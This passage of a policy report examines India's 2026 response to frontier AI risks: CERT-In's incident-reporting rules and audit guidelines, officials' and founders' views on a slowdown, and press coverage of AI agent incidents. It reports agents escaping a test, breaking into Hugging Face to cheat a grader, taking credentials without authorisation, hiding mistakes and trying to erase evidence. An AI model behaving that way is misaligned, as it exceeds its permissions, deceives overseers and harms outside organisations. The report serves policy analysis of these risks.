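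| Adalat AI | Court updates in Indian languages | Updates would stop until it changed models |
| National e-Governance Division | Building and running citizen services | Code would remain, but any service that ran on Claude would fail |

The work with CERT-In trains Indian staff and lowers India's exposure to attack, even if it lasts only a year, because every repair is permanent. Running government portals on Claude is riskier. If millions of people applied for benefits through an assistant that runs on Claude, an order like the one in June would interrupt a public service, and the government would have more to lose in any dispute with Washington.

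A laboratory in Bengaluru or Delhi would not change who controls the models. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic will give India the weights, and an American export order would apply to the company wherever its engineers worked. The laboratory is meant to apply Claude, so it also will not give India the independent testing of foreign models that the IndiaAI Safety Institute has yet to provide.

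Indian companies have been expanding their ties with Anthropic since June. In October, the IT services company HCLTech agreed to set up a business unit devoted to Anthropic and a centre for building AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *HCLTech partners with Anthropic to expand enterprise AI deployment with safety controls* (2026). These companies have evidently decided that the benefits outweigh the risk of another interruption, and the money they are risking is their own. A ministry that uses Claude to run a benefits portal takes that risk on behalf of people who may have no other way to apply, so it should first make sure that the portal also works with a different model, or without one.

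## How officials, founders and investors answered the September 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies building frontier models to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, citing the risks of cyberattacks, catastrophic economic disruption and losing control of AI systems. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind also backed stronger safety measures, as Das reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (2026).

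Sources at MeitY said on 21 September that India had no reason to pause, because it does not build frontier models. They also said organisations already had to report incidents in which AI agents went beyond their tasks, which is only partly true. Indian founders disagreed about regulation and the laboratories' motives, and a co-founder of Sarvam wanted India to speed up.

### The ministry's refusal to pause

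In response to the call, unnamed officials told PTI, an Indian news agency, that the government was concerned about safety but saw no need to stop research. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They said India had intended from the beginning to build applications and models that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models.

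Their argument has four steps, the last of which Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) supplied a week later:

1. The danger comes from new frontier models.
2. India does not train frontier models.
3. Pausing Indian research would therefore not reduce the danger.
4. A pause would delay Indian capabilities that are only starting to develop.

The officials' argument holds for training. Sarvam's larger model was about a year behind the frontier when it launched, so stopping work in September would not have changed the danger from the leading models. But Amodei had addressed the companies at the frontier. The officials did not answer the harder question his call raised for India, which is whether it should support a slowdown elsewhere.

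India's interests on that question are mixed. A slowdown at the frontier would give Indian banks more time to fix their software before attackers got better tools, and would give Indian developers a chance to narrow the gap with leading models. But CERT-In wants the best available models for its defensive work, and a slowdown by American companies alone might do little to hold back attackers who could use Chinese models. India could have backed a slowdown at the frontier while continuing its own research.

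The claim that India is not at the frontier may also stop being true. In July, the ministry was reportedly speeding up work on Indian frontier models, and BharatGen plans a trillion-parameter model. The officials did not say what level of capability would make them reconsider.

The biggest gap in the argument is deployment. India imports frontier models along with their faults. The Pune bank was exposed through a model trained outside India, and attackers could have used such a model against it even if the bank had bought no AI.

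CERT-In made much the same point less than four weeks later. On 15 October it warned about two kinds of AI attacker, agents that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and agents run by criminals. Both had exploited old, well-known security gaps, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). That is fairly encouraging for deployers, who can close such gaps without waiting for AI companies in California to slow down.

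### Does a duty to report already exist?

PTI also asked whether the government would tighten incident reporting after recent cases of AI agents acting beyond their tasks. The officials replied that cyber incidents "include an incident of this nature" and already had to be reported. They said they were tightening the deadline and content requirements for reports.

The duty comes from CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), which are binding, unlike the Governance Guidelines. CERT-In's *Advisories* page still linked to them in October 2026. They apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations. Each must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. It must also keep 180 days of system logs in India and hand them over with the report.

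An annex lists 20 types of reportable incident, including data breaches, unauthorised access to computer systems, and attacks on digital payments. The last type covers "attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities" that target systems related to AI and machine learning. No entry explicitly lists an AI system misbehaving on its own, which is unsurprising because the list dates from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

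Some misbehaviour still qualifies under other entries. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* define an incident as a real or suspected adverse event that violates a security policy and results in, for example, unauthorised access, disruption or unauthorised changes to data. The definition does not require a human attacker.

Business Standard reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models that month. These included concealing mistakes, acquiring credentials without authorisation and communicating between supposedly isolated environments. The rules would treat these behaviours differently. The answers below are likely readings of the directions and the FAQs, but a court could disagree with some of them.

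| Incident | Must someone report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tricks the Pune bank's assistant into revealing account details | Yes | It is a data breach and an attack on an AI system |
| The bank's own agent takes a password without permission and opens customer records | Very probably | Unauthorised access is on the list, and no attacker is necessary |
| A foreign developer's agent escapes from a test and enters an Indian company's server | Yes | The Indian company must report once it notices, and the developer probably must too |
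| The same agent enters only servers outside India | Probably not | No Indian computer is involved |
| An agent hides a mistake from its user but stays within its permissions | Probably not | There is no security breach |
| A developer finds that its new model can break into banking software | No | A dangerous ability is not an incident |

The officials were therefore right about agents that break into Indian systems. But the reporting duty does not cover the early warnings that matter most in frontier safety, such as a dangerous ability that a developer discovers before release, or a model that deceives its users without breaching any system. CERT-In even lets organisations decide whether to report a software flaw that nobody has exploited.

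#### Foreign developers

On whether the directions cover foreign firms with Indian customers, CERT-In says they apply to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents. It cites section 75 of the Information Technology Act, which extends the Act to offences committed abroad if they involve a computer in India. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2022) noted that a company serving Indian users must also name a contact person for CERT-In, even if it has no office in the country.

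On paper, OpenAI would have to tell CERT-In within six hours of noticing that one of its agents had entered an Indian company's server. Neither a confidentiality clause nor an agreement that the customer would report instead would remove this duty. Any organisation that notices an incident must report it itself.

Enforcement is less certain. CERT-In states that its FAQs are not a legal document, so the broad reading of "any entity" might not survive a challenge. In 2022 the maximum penalty was a year in prison, a fine of one lakh rupees (about $1,100) or both, and CERT-In said that year that it would penalize only deliberate failures to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic now have offices in India, so the agency can at least contact them locally.

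#### When the six hours start

CERT-In accepts an incomplete report at first, with the details to follow. The FAQs also limit the six-hour deadline to severe incidents on public infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or very frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect human safety.

The larger problem is that the reporting period starts only when someone notices the breach. CERT-In said in October that most of the companies these AI models and agents had targeted did not know that anyone had breached their networks, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026). If an agent copied the Pune bank's customer files on 1 October and the bank found out on 22 October, a report that evening would be on time, even though it came three weeks after the theft. Better monitoring could save weeks, compared with a few hours at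 most from a shorter deadline.

The AI developer may know sooner because it can read its agent's logs. In such cases, the developer's duty to report is more valuable than the victim's, but it is also the duty CERT-In would find hardest to enforce.

### The November guidelines

CERT-In issued guidelines on AI security audits on 4 November, six weeks after the officials had promised tighter norms. Government and private organisations were to report all AI-related security incidents to the agency within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The deadline and the 180-day period for keeping logs are unchanged from 2022. The main changes are the explicit mention of AI-related incidents and the added rules on audits.

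Organisations are to class every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on how severe an incident would be, how autonomously the system acts, how sensitive and exposed its data is, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The Pune bank's assistant would probably be low or moderate risk while it only answered questions. Its risk class would rise once it could open account records and prepare transfers, because it would have more autonomy and could cause losses that are hard to reverse.

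The class determines how deep, frequent and independent an audit should be. Audits cover nine areas, including data quality, privacy, bias and model risk management. Companies must also be able to trace training data, prompts and changes to the system. A bank that rents an American model can record its own prompts, but it would need the developer's help to trace the training data. If CERT-In insists on this tracing, Indian customers will have a reason to demand information that developers rarely volunteer.

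It isn't clear that CERT-In can require organisations to comply. The guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they take effect or what happens to organisations that ignore them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). MeitY's March 2024 advisory had a similar defect. But CERT-In avoided the earlier confusion over start-ups by saying in the guidelines themselves that small firms with high-risk or critical systems would not be exempt.

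An organisation that ignores the six-hour rule can still face a penalty under the 2022 directions if the incident is on the old list. The uncertainty mostly affects the new duties on audits and tracing, and AI incidents that the old list does not cover.

### Binding rules for models or for their uses

Two executives whom Business Standard interviewed in September disagreed about where binding rules should apply. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured leaned towards "binding oversight for frontier AI", with a regulator that would demand tests, delay releases, investigate incidents and order fixes. Lower-risk applications would stay under voluntary standards. He thought industry bodies could agree on benchmarks and attack-testing methods, but could only coordinate their members without legal authority.

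Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would keep rules voluntary for models and make them binding for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He argued that a blanket AI law could burden start-ups and global capability centres, the Indian offices where multinationals do much of their technical work. These businesses mostly use or build on models that others have trained.

He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if an AI system in India caused systemic harm, for instance in health care or critical infrastructure. A binding rule adopted only after systemic harm would come too late to prevent it. Waiting for frontier scale is more sensible, but someone would have to define "frontier scale". BharatGen's trillion-parameter model would be very large by Indian standards but might still be far less capable than the leading models when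 it came out.

The two proposals would have much the same effect on a lender whose model rejects applicants because of their caste, since both would impose binding rules on the lender. They differ over a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability. Under Mangalwedhe's plan, the Pune bank would have to control how it used the model, but nobody in India could require the developer to test it. Padmanabhuni's regulator could require tests and keep the model off the Indian market until it passed them.

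Even with that power, the regulator could not stop a criminal in another country from using the model against the Pune bank while Indian customers waited for approval. It would protect Indians mainly from faults in products they buy, and much less from attackers. Protection from attackers depends on decisions by the developer and its home government, which is one reason for India to take a position on the slowdown itself.

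AiEnsured would also gain customers if tests became compulsory, and many start-ups would save money if tests stayed voluntary.

### Would the laboratories slow down?

Pankit Desai, who heads the cybersecurity company Sequretek, did not expect the laboratories to stop developing models. "They need to walk the talk," he told Das. He said that companies were competing with each other and that China might go ahead if the United States stopped, and he doubted that countries in opposing camps would agree on a global slowdown. He also saw little reason for the companies to hold back because, he said, AI now needs only investment in infrastructure to improve, while earlier technologies needed skilled people.

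Sridhar Vembu, Zoho's co-founder and chief scientist, told PTI on 23 September that the laboratories wanted everyone else to slow down "so they can move faster and monopolise the market". According to Business Standard's *AI doom fears overstated, global pause unrealistic* (2026), he said a company that sincerely wanted to slow down could do so alone. He also thought the strategy would fail because there were too many competing models and prices were falling fast.

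Desai's point about competition is a good reply to Vembu. A laboratory that slowed down alone would lose customers to its rivals, and someone else would soon have the most capable model, so the danger would hardly change. An honest laboratory would therefore ask the whole industry to slow down, just as a cynical one would. Their motives would be easier to judge from details such as whether they accepted outside inspection of their own training.

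Vembu's suspicion is still reasonable, since a rule that kept the current ranking in place would benefit the companies at the top. Zoho also has a stake in this, because it sells business software and launched an AI product, Zia Chat, the same day.

He said catastrophic predictions deserved more attention than they used to, though he was "absolutely not" worried about them himself. He worried more about people losing their judgment and skills as they came to depend on AI, and about jobs in software engineering. In 2023 he had asked the government to regulate AI immediately. By 2026 he expected regulation to lag behind technology, as it had with cars, which became common before there were rules for them.

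In October, Vembu said falling AI costs could put sophisticated cyberattacks within reach of more people, but India could use the same technology to find its weaknesses faster (Webindia123, *Cheaper cost for superintelligence could empower cyber attackers, but also strengthen defence*, 2026). Both effects are likely, and which is larger in India will depend on how quickly organisations install security patches.

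He advised the government to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China and to fund basic research in every sector. He thought this could be done for $100–200 million, far less than the tens of billions that global companies spend on frontier models. That is also less than a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget.

Das reported more immediate advice for companies that buy AI, which was to use cheaper, less capable models for now. This is a small slowdown that any deployer can choose for itself. A less capable model can tell the Pune bank's customers their balance, and it could do less damage if it went wrong. But it might also be easier to trick, so the bank would still have to test it.

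### Sarvam wants to speed up

Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, described the danger in stronger terms than the ministry had but still wanted India to go faster. At a media event on 26 September, he said that the immediate consequence of AI was its use by rogue players and that "this is a weapon system now". He said India therefore needed its own "defence layer", according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He also warned that AI could "go the other way if not regulated".

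The case for acceleration is understandable because India spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos, and a capable Indian security model would have made the country less dependent on Washington's decisions. Sarvam has named cybersecurity as one area where it wants to develop its models further.

But a security model could help attackers too, and Sarvam has let anyone download its two main models without publishing a cyber evaluation of them. If Kumar is right that AI is now a weapon, Sarvam should test any security model for misuse before deciding whether to release its weights, and it should publish the results.

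In November, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" and called for Indian technology that put Indian languages and speech first, as reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, had said something similar after the American export order in June. Raghavan's warning was also a sales argument, since Sarvam sells the alternative, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 had given Indian customers a good reason to listen.

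### Years of work without a better model

Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs Nasscom and runs Fractal Analytics, said in September that companies had five to ten years of work ahead putting AI to use, even if innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026). He did not treat a slowdown as a threat to Indian business.

Velamakanni was talking about adoption and was not endorsing a pause, but his estimate weakens the economic objection to one. If existing models can keep Indian IT companies busy until at least 2031, a slowdown of a year or two at the frontier would cost them little. They might benefit, because developers would replace models less often and the companies would have less retesting of clients' systems to do.

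Nasscom has mostly discussed safety as a source of business. In June it listed cybersecurity and AI governance among the new opportunities for Indian services companies, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution*. Clients will need this help. But if a company is paid both to install an AI agent and to check it, it has a reason to be lenient, so the independent audits in CERT-In's guidelines would be useful.

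The trade body also put growth first in its requests for the 2027–28 budget. It asked for a three-year scheme to help technology companies develop AI products, retrain staff and create jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme*. It also asked for cybersecurity support for small businesses. This smaller request may do more for safety than the others, because small firms often cannot afford security staff, and the attackers in CERT-In's October warning relied on well-known gaps.

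### Investors and research groups

None of these statements came from a venture fund, and founders' views are weak evidence of what their investors think. A founder may want light rules in order to launch quickly, while a fund that owns shares in 30 companies may prefer strict rules that prevent a sector-wide scandal. The venture capitalist Martin Casado criticized the March 2024 advisory, but his criticism doesn't show how funds active in India view a slowdown in frontier AI development, or what they would spend on safety.

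How much they spend on safety would also depend on what counts as safety. Sequretek sells cybersecurity, which protects customers against many kinds of attack, including AI-assisted ones. AiEnsured tests AI systems, and Padmanabhuni's examples of what to test for in foreign models were mainly bias and fairness. An investor could call both AI safety companies, but the work described here does not include testing frontier models for severe risks.

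The government could also become an investor, since its support for Sarvam's computing may convert into a small stake in the company. MeitY would then help write the rules for a developer that the state partly owned. The stake would be too small to explain the refusal to pause, but it would be another reason for someone outside the ministry to check Sarvam's models.

Reliance and Adani announced their data centre plans seven months before Amodei's call, so they were not responding to it. If Velamakanni is right about the years of work ahead, Indian demand for computing would keep growing during a slowdown in training, because companies also need chips to run the models they already have.

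Padmanabhuni and Mangalwedhe want independent testing. Several Indian research groups could do part of it, including the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the ASTRA team at Ashoka University and the teams behind the IndiaAI Mission's 13 safety projects.

These groups mostly study harms in lending, schools, farming and public services, and they would need more money to move into frontier testing. The mission's safety budget is about a fifth of what the government agreed to spend on computing for Sarvam.

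## Indian press coverage of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of American companies' test environments and reached outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

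Indian news outlets covered the disclosure the next day, mostly as a story about OpenAI. Commentary on what India should do came about seven weeks later, after people inside the American companies had raised the alarm. Most commentators wanted India to test AI systems or adopt stricter rules, and one wanted it to promote an international pause.

### A sample of 19 articles

The counts below come from 19 articles that 11 outlets published between 22 July and 3 October 2026. Hindustan Times published eight and Business Standard two. The other nine outlets published one each: The New Indian Express, The Pioneer, Deccan Chronicle, Free Press Journal, the magazine Open, the news site NewKerala, the film and politics site Gulte, and the Malayalam outlets Mathrubhumi and Manorama News.

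| Kind of article | Number | Discuss what India should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agency copy | 2 | 0 |
| News of unclear origin, possibly from foreign papers | 3 | 0 |
| Staff reporting and explainers | 5 | 1 |
| Editorials, opinion and analysis | 9 | 6 |

| Main proposal for India | Number |
|---|---|
| Independent testing or oversight | 3 |
| New laws, or stricter rules for risky uses | 2 |
| More investment in safety | 1 |
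| Promoting an international pause | 1 |
| None | 12 |

These numbers are a rough guide at best. The articles came from web searches, not a random sample, and one newspaper supplied 42% of them. Searches in Hindi found nothing, probably more because of how the searches were done than because of a lack of Hindi coverage. Most of the articles were sorted by headline and summary, so the numbers will omit proposals that appear only in the full text.

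The sample also leaves out reports that were mainly about how Indian officials or companies responded, such as MeitY's refusal to pause and CERT-In's October warning about AI attackers. Including them would raise the number of news stories with an Indian angle. Firm percentages would require a random sample of articles from complete archives in several languages, with two people classifying each article independently.

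### News from company statements

Five of the articles appeared on 22 and 23 July. The news agency ANI stayed close to OpenAI's account. Its article *OpenAI, Hugging Face Boost Security After AI Exploit* (2026), which NewKerala carried, was largely about the two companies' stricter controls and joint investigation. A summary on the same page described the setting as a "controlled internal benchmark test", which is odd because the test ended with a break-in at another company.

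Hindustan Times used much more vivid language. Its headlines that week included *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* (2026), *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* (2026) and *The machine that picked its own lock* (2026). These headlines make loss of control easy to grasp, but they also make the models sound like prisoners who wanted to be free. According to ANI, the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test.

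The summary of the explainer about the lock also mentioned "a Chinese model that came to the rescue". This would have made a good story for the Indian press, because Indian companies had been looking at Chinese models since the American export order in June.

The Malayalam coverage also stressed loss of control. Manorama News (2026) reported on 22 July that an AI agent had gone out of control and hacked a company, and that OpenAI had admitted a security failure. In October, Mathrubhumi's *എഐ ഏജന്റുകൾ നിയന്ത്രണം വിട്ട സംഭവം* (2026) reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations about its agents, using the same Malayalam phrase for "out of control".

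No headline or summary in the sample mentions whether any of those organisations were Indian. It would have been worth asking CERT-In, because an Indian company told by OpenAI that its systems had been breached would have had to report the breach to the agency.

Indian readers learned the scale of the attack in late August from Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). The headline conflated two groups of agents. According to the later account by Ravindran and Joshi, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The summary also reported that the agents had cheated on tests and tried to hide or erase the evidence.

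By mid-September, Indian coverage was about whether AI development should slow down, and it still focused on foreign figures. *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, named competition, American reluctance and geopolitics as the obstacles. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) contrasted the AI laboratories' leaders with President Trump, who had responded with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

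Open Magazine observed that governments can demand accountability from AI companies, but can also favour faster development because they want their countries to lead in AI. This applies to India, where the government both writes AI policy and funds Indian models.

Only one of the ten news stories and explainers discussed India's own choices. Business Standard reported on 23 September that the incidents had renewed debate over whether India needed binding oversight, independent testing and tougher safeguards. This is understandable, since the attack took place on foreign companies' systems and those companies supplied most of the evidence. Even without a source at OpenAI, though, reporters in Mumbai or Delhi could have asked a bank which agents it used and who had tested them.

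### Why the commentary came in September

All nine opinion pieces appeared between 9 September and 1 October. The attack had been public since July, but on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about increasingly capable AI, and four days later Amodei called for a slowdown. The dates suggest that American insiders did more than the breach to start the Indian debate. With only nine pieces, however, a couple of missed columns from July would weaken this conclusion.

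The earliest piece, *Is India Ready for What AI Is Becoming?* (Rao, 2026), appeared in Gulte and reached people who may never read a business newspaper. It begins with Coxon's resignation and a craze for AI-generated photos in the style of the 1980s. Rao wanted mandatory safety tests, human oversight and clear accountability for AI in health care, banking, policing and elections, without needless restrictions on other systems. Rao would also require companies to test "powerful models" for safety. This requirement goes further than rules on particular uses, because it could apply to a foreign developer as well as to a bank in Pune that uses its model.

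Hindustan Times published four of the nine. One was the October article calling for an Indian safety institute. Another, *The door is open* (2026), argued that India could use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for emerging economies.

The other two were mostly about AI companies. *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026) called for auditors to have full access to models in the laboratory and after release, because models often behave differently on real-world data. Indian auditors could examine released models at a bank or hospital, but to examine models in the laboratory they would need an invitation from the developer or a law that made access a condition of selling in India.

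The newspaper's editorial, *AI security needs to get much more robust* (2026), went too far in claiming that nobody can fully control a system that has started to discover loopholes by itself. Companies can close loopholes and watch for new ones, and the summer's incidents are evidence of poor containment and monitoring, not proof that control is impossible. The editorial's concern about agents hiding what they have done is better founded. CERT-In relies on organisations to keep 180 days of system logs, which will be of limited use if an agent can alter them. A second copy that the agent cannot access would help.

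Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial published two days after Amodei's call, warned that self-regulation would be challenging.

#### Safety as a condition for adoption

In *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, an analysis in Free Press Journal, Chatterjee (2026) addressed the Indian fear that too much talk of risk will slow innovation. Chatterjee argued that safety is part of the infrastructure a country needs to use AI on a large scale. Ignoring safety can hinder adoption, even though it may seem to help innovation, because failures have larger consequences when systems act on their own.

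The argument suits India, whose software companies earn money by putting AI into clients' systems. A foreign insurer that has read about the Hugging Face attack will want to know how its Indian supplier contains agents, and a supplier with good test results should win the contract more easily. The argument works less well for harms to outsiders, because a company's agent can harm other people while its customers remain satisfied. Adoption alone therefore won't give the company enough reason to be careful.

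Chatterjee also quoted Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy. Mali said India might not be building frontier models but could "certainly become the victim of one". He wanted regulation to cover what AI can do autonomously as well as what it says.

India's AI-specific rules have mostly covered the content AI produces. The March 2024 advisory dealt with unreliable answers and deepfakes, and the binding rules of February 2026 deal with AI-generated content. Labelling a chatbot's answers does not stop an agent from taking a password. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman's recent warning, which Chatterjee reported, did include cyberattacks, but combined them with fraud, manipulation of public opinion and interference in elections.

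### Ravindran and Joshi on unchecked training runs

The best-connected opinion writer was Balaraman Ravindran, whose piece with Jayat Joshi appeared in The New Indian Express on 20 September. Ravindran had chaired both committees behind the Governance Guidelines and sits on the government's expert committee on AI policy.

Ravindran and Joshi noted that similar incidents had occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. They rejected two popular explanations as too limited: that the agents "went rogue", and that they "only did what they were rewarded for". The second explains much of the agents' behaviour. An automated grader was scoring their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked so that they could cheat it more convincingly. But the rewards do not explain why a company was running so many capable agents in an environment that could not contain them.

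Ravindran and Joshi's explanation is partly financial. Investors have put enormous sums into frontier AI on the promise of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Ravindran and Joshi compare this to a laboratory that shows it can light a fire and promises to build a star. A company that has raised money this way has a strong reason to continue a promising experiment and less reason to pause and check that it is contained.

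The models' safeguards had been turned off, as such tests require, but according to Ravindran and Joshi, the testers failed to keep any monitoring in place. OpenAI needed about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened.

If India starts testing frontier models itself, it should keep the security alarms around a model running even when it turns off the model's refusals. An Indian laboratory that ran such a model without safeguards could cause the next breach. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would therefore need engineers who can contain a model as well as people who can write good test questions.

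#### Three measures for India

The summary above the article calls for independent system checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. On independent checks, a caption describes the existing guidelines as thoughtfully drawn up but adds that India still needs experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". Ravindran chaired the committees that drafted the guidelines, so this is a polite admission that India has a policy without the people to carry it out. Ravindran also has an interest in the advice, because a research centre at Ravindran's university, IIT Madras, could compete for the work, though very few institutions in India could do it.

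Tiered access usually means that only approved users get the most capable models, while everyone else gets weaker or more restricted ones. Anthropic did this with Mythos. India could make its own rules about which ministries and companies may connect powerful agents to critical systems, but it found in June that it cannot put itself in the top tier of an American company's programme.

The proposal on reporting is the clearest change from the Governance Guidelines. Ravindran's committee had recommended voluntary reports but expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory later, so the proposal is not a reversal, though it came quickly, ten months after the guidelines.

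The telecom regulator has since proposed something similar for its own industry. Airtel, Jio and other companies would be directly answerable for failures of the AI they use, including AI from outside suppliers (Hindustan Times, *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator*, 2026).

These remedies do not fully address the problem that Ravindran and Joshi describe. They trace the danger to unchecked training runs, but those take place in American laboratories, which Indian inspectors have no right to enter. The three measures would do more about agents already at work in India. They could also cover training runs at Sarvam and BharatGen. These runs are much less risky for now, but they depend on public money, so the government could start there without anyone's permission.

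### MK's temporary pause

Six days earlier, MK had made a more ambitious proposal in a column in The Pioneer. The newspaper's website gives the author's full name, Mithun MK, but no occupation or affiliation. MK criticised the BRICS leaders, who had just met in New Delhi, for discussing how to adopt AI while the companies that build it were warning that development had become reckless.

MK relied on recent failures rather than predictions. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the column cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, two months earlier. It also cited Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three cases where the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

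Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. These companies run many tests, and a million runs at that rate would produce about 21 break-ins. The rate comes from tests, some designed to bring out hacking skills, so it does not indicate how often an ordinary customer's agent would break in.

The pause in the column has several parts:

- Frontier companies would accept independent evaluators on their premises, with access to training systems, safety practices and incident reports.
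- Governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a temporary halt.
- The agreement would have a fixed date for review.
- India would open talks with the United States, China and other countries that have frontier developers.

The capability levels are the most practical part because they avoid an argument about when a model counts as artificial general intelligence. Indian minister Vaishnaw should find them easy to accept, since he endorsed such thresholds in February.

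MK anticipated the suspicion that a pause would protect the leading companies, and wanted India to combine restraint with wider access to AI, public computing and models in local languages. These aims are compatible if the pause covers only new frontier models, since Indian developers could use the time to catch up, but they conflict if wider access means releasing the weights of very capable models.

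Verification would be the hardest part. Inspectors would need access to both Chinese and American laboratories, and each government would worry about spies and about what the other was hiding. India's working relations with both countries would help it host talks, but it has no frontier laboratory to offer as a concession. MK argued that countries without frontier laboratories deserve a say before they absorb the disruption. This is a fair argument for including them in talks, but it gives the United States and China little reason to agree.

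The column also criticized the Modi government for creating forums, missions and declarations around AI without ever publicly arguing that some technical progress might need to slow down. A week later, MeitY sources ruled out slowing Indian research but did not address the idea of an Indian diplomatic effort.

### No sceptical column

None of the nine opinion pieces sets out to argue that fears about frontier AI are exaggerated. MK came closest, writing that there was room for scepticism about human extinction and that no government should base policy on one researcher's worst-case forecast. Rao cautioned that Coxon's resignation did not prove that self-improving AI would inevitably become dangerous, but both writers still wanted governments to act.

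Zoho's Sridhar Vembu, the best-known Indian sceptic that month, gave his views in an interview. A columnist could have made a respectable case for scepticism from the facts in the other articles. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, the testers had switched off safeguards that released models have, and Anthropic found only three break-ins among its many runs. The companies warning of the danger also stand to gain from rules that slow their competitors.

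The sceptical case has weaknesses. Booth pointed out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse, and criminals can also try to remove a model's safeguards. But readers could have judged the proposals for new rules better if someone had argued the sceptical case properly. Searches for articles about the incidents tend to find worried writers, so they may well have missed sceptical columns.

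The worry continued after the sample period. In November, Hindustan Times's *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) followed up a warning that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had given at the newspaper's own summit. The Hitavada's *Tread Cautiously* (2026), an editorial of 5 December, argued that digital sovereignty calls for regulated access to AI as well as free access. This position was unusual in a country whose government had spent months asking for more access to Anthropic's models. The editorial drew on remarks by Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was in India that week to announce the company's new laboratory.

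### What readers may think

Editors' opinions are poor evidence of what the public thinks. Chatterjee wrote that most Indians still think of AI as a chatbot and associate its dangers with scams, deepfakes and job losses. This is plausible, but it is a columnist's impression rather than a survey result.

The international survey of trust in AI that Rawat and colleagues cited is only loosely relevant. Its figure for emerging economies combines India with other countries, and people who trust a chatbot to summarise a letter may still object to an agent that can move their money. To measure Indians' trust in agents, a pollster would have to ask them about chatbots and agents separately, in their own languages, and include people who have never used either.

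## The turn towards an AI law, July to December 2026

The government had already begun to move away from relying on existing law by the time newspapers were calling for stricter AI rules in September 2026. In December 2025, it had told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. Ten months later, Vaishnaw said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required one. He promised that MeitY would publish a consultation paper by about 8 November to set out the government's ideas and invite comments. As of 6 December, the ministry had published neither the paper nor a bill, so the best evidence about the planned law is what Vaishnaw and Krishnan have said in speeches and interviews.

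### From "may be needed" to a "threshold"

Vaishnaw raised the idea of an AI law on 9 June. He told PTI that the government had dealt with some problems under the Information Technology Act, but that there was "a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed so much since parliament passed the Act in 2000. He was already discussing this with industry, according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

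At a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July, Krishnan said existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He gave no timetable, because his officials can prepare a draft but do not decide when a bill comes out. On 9 July, he said the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting a bill, as Nadkarni reports.

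Later that month, he told the business channel NDTV Profit that the "loudest voice against AI regulation" had been American, but that the United States was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that India did not intend to copy either the European Union's comprehensive AI Act or the United States' initial, lighter approach. Krishnan warned that designing a law for such a fast-moving technology would take some time.

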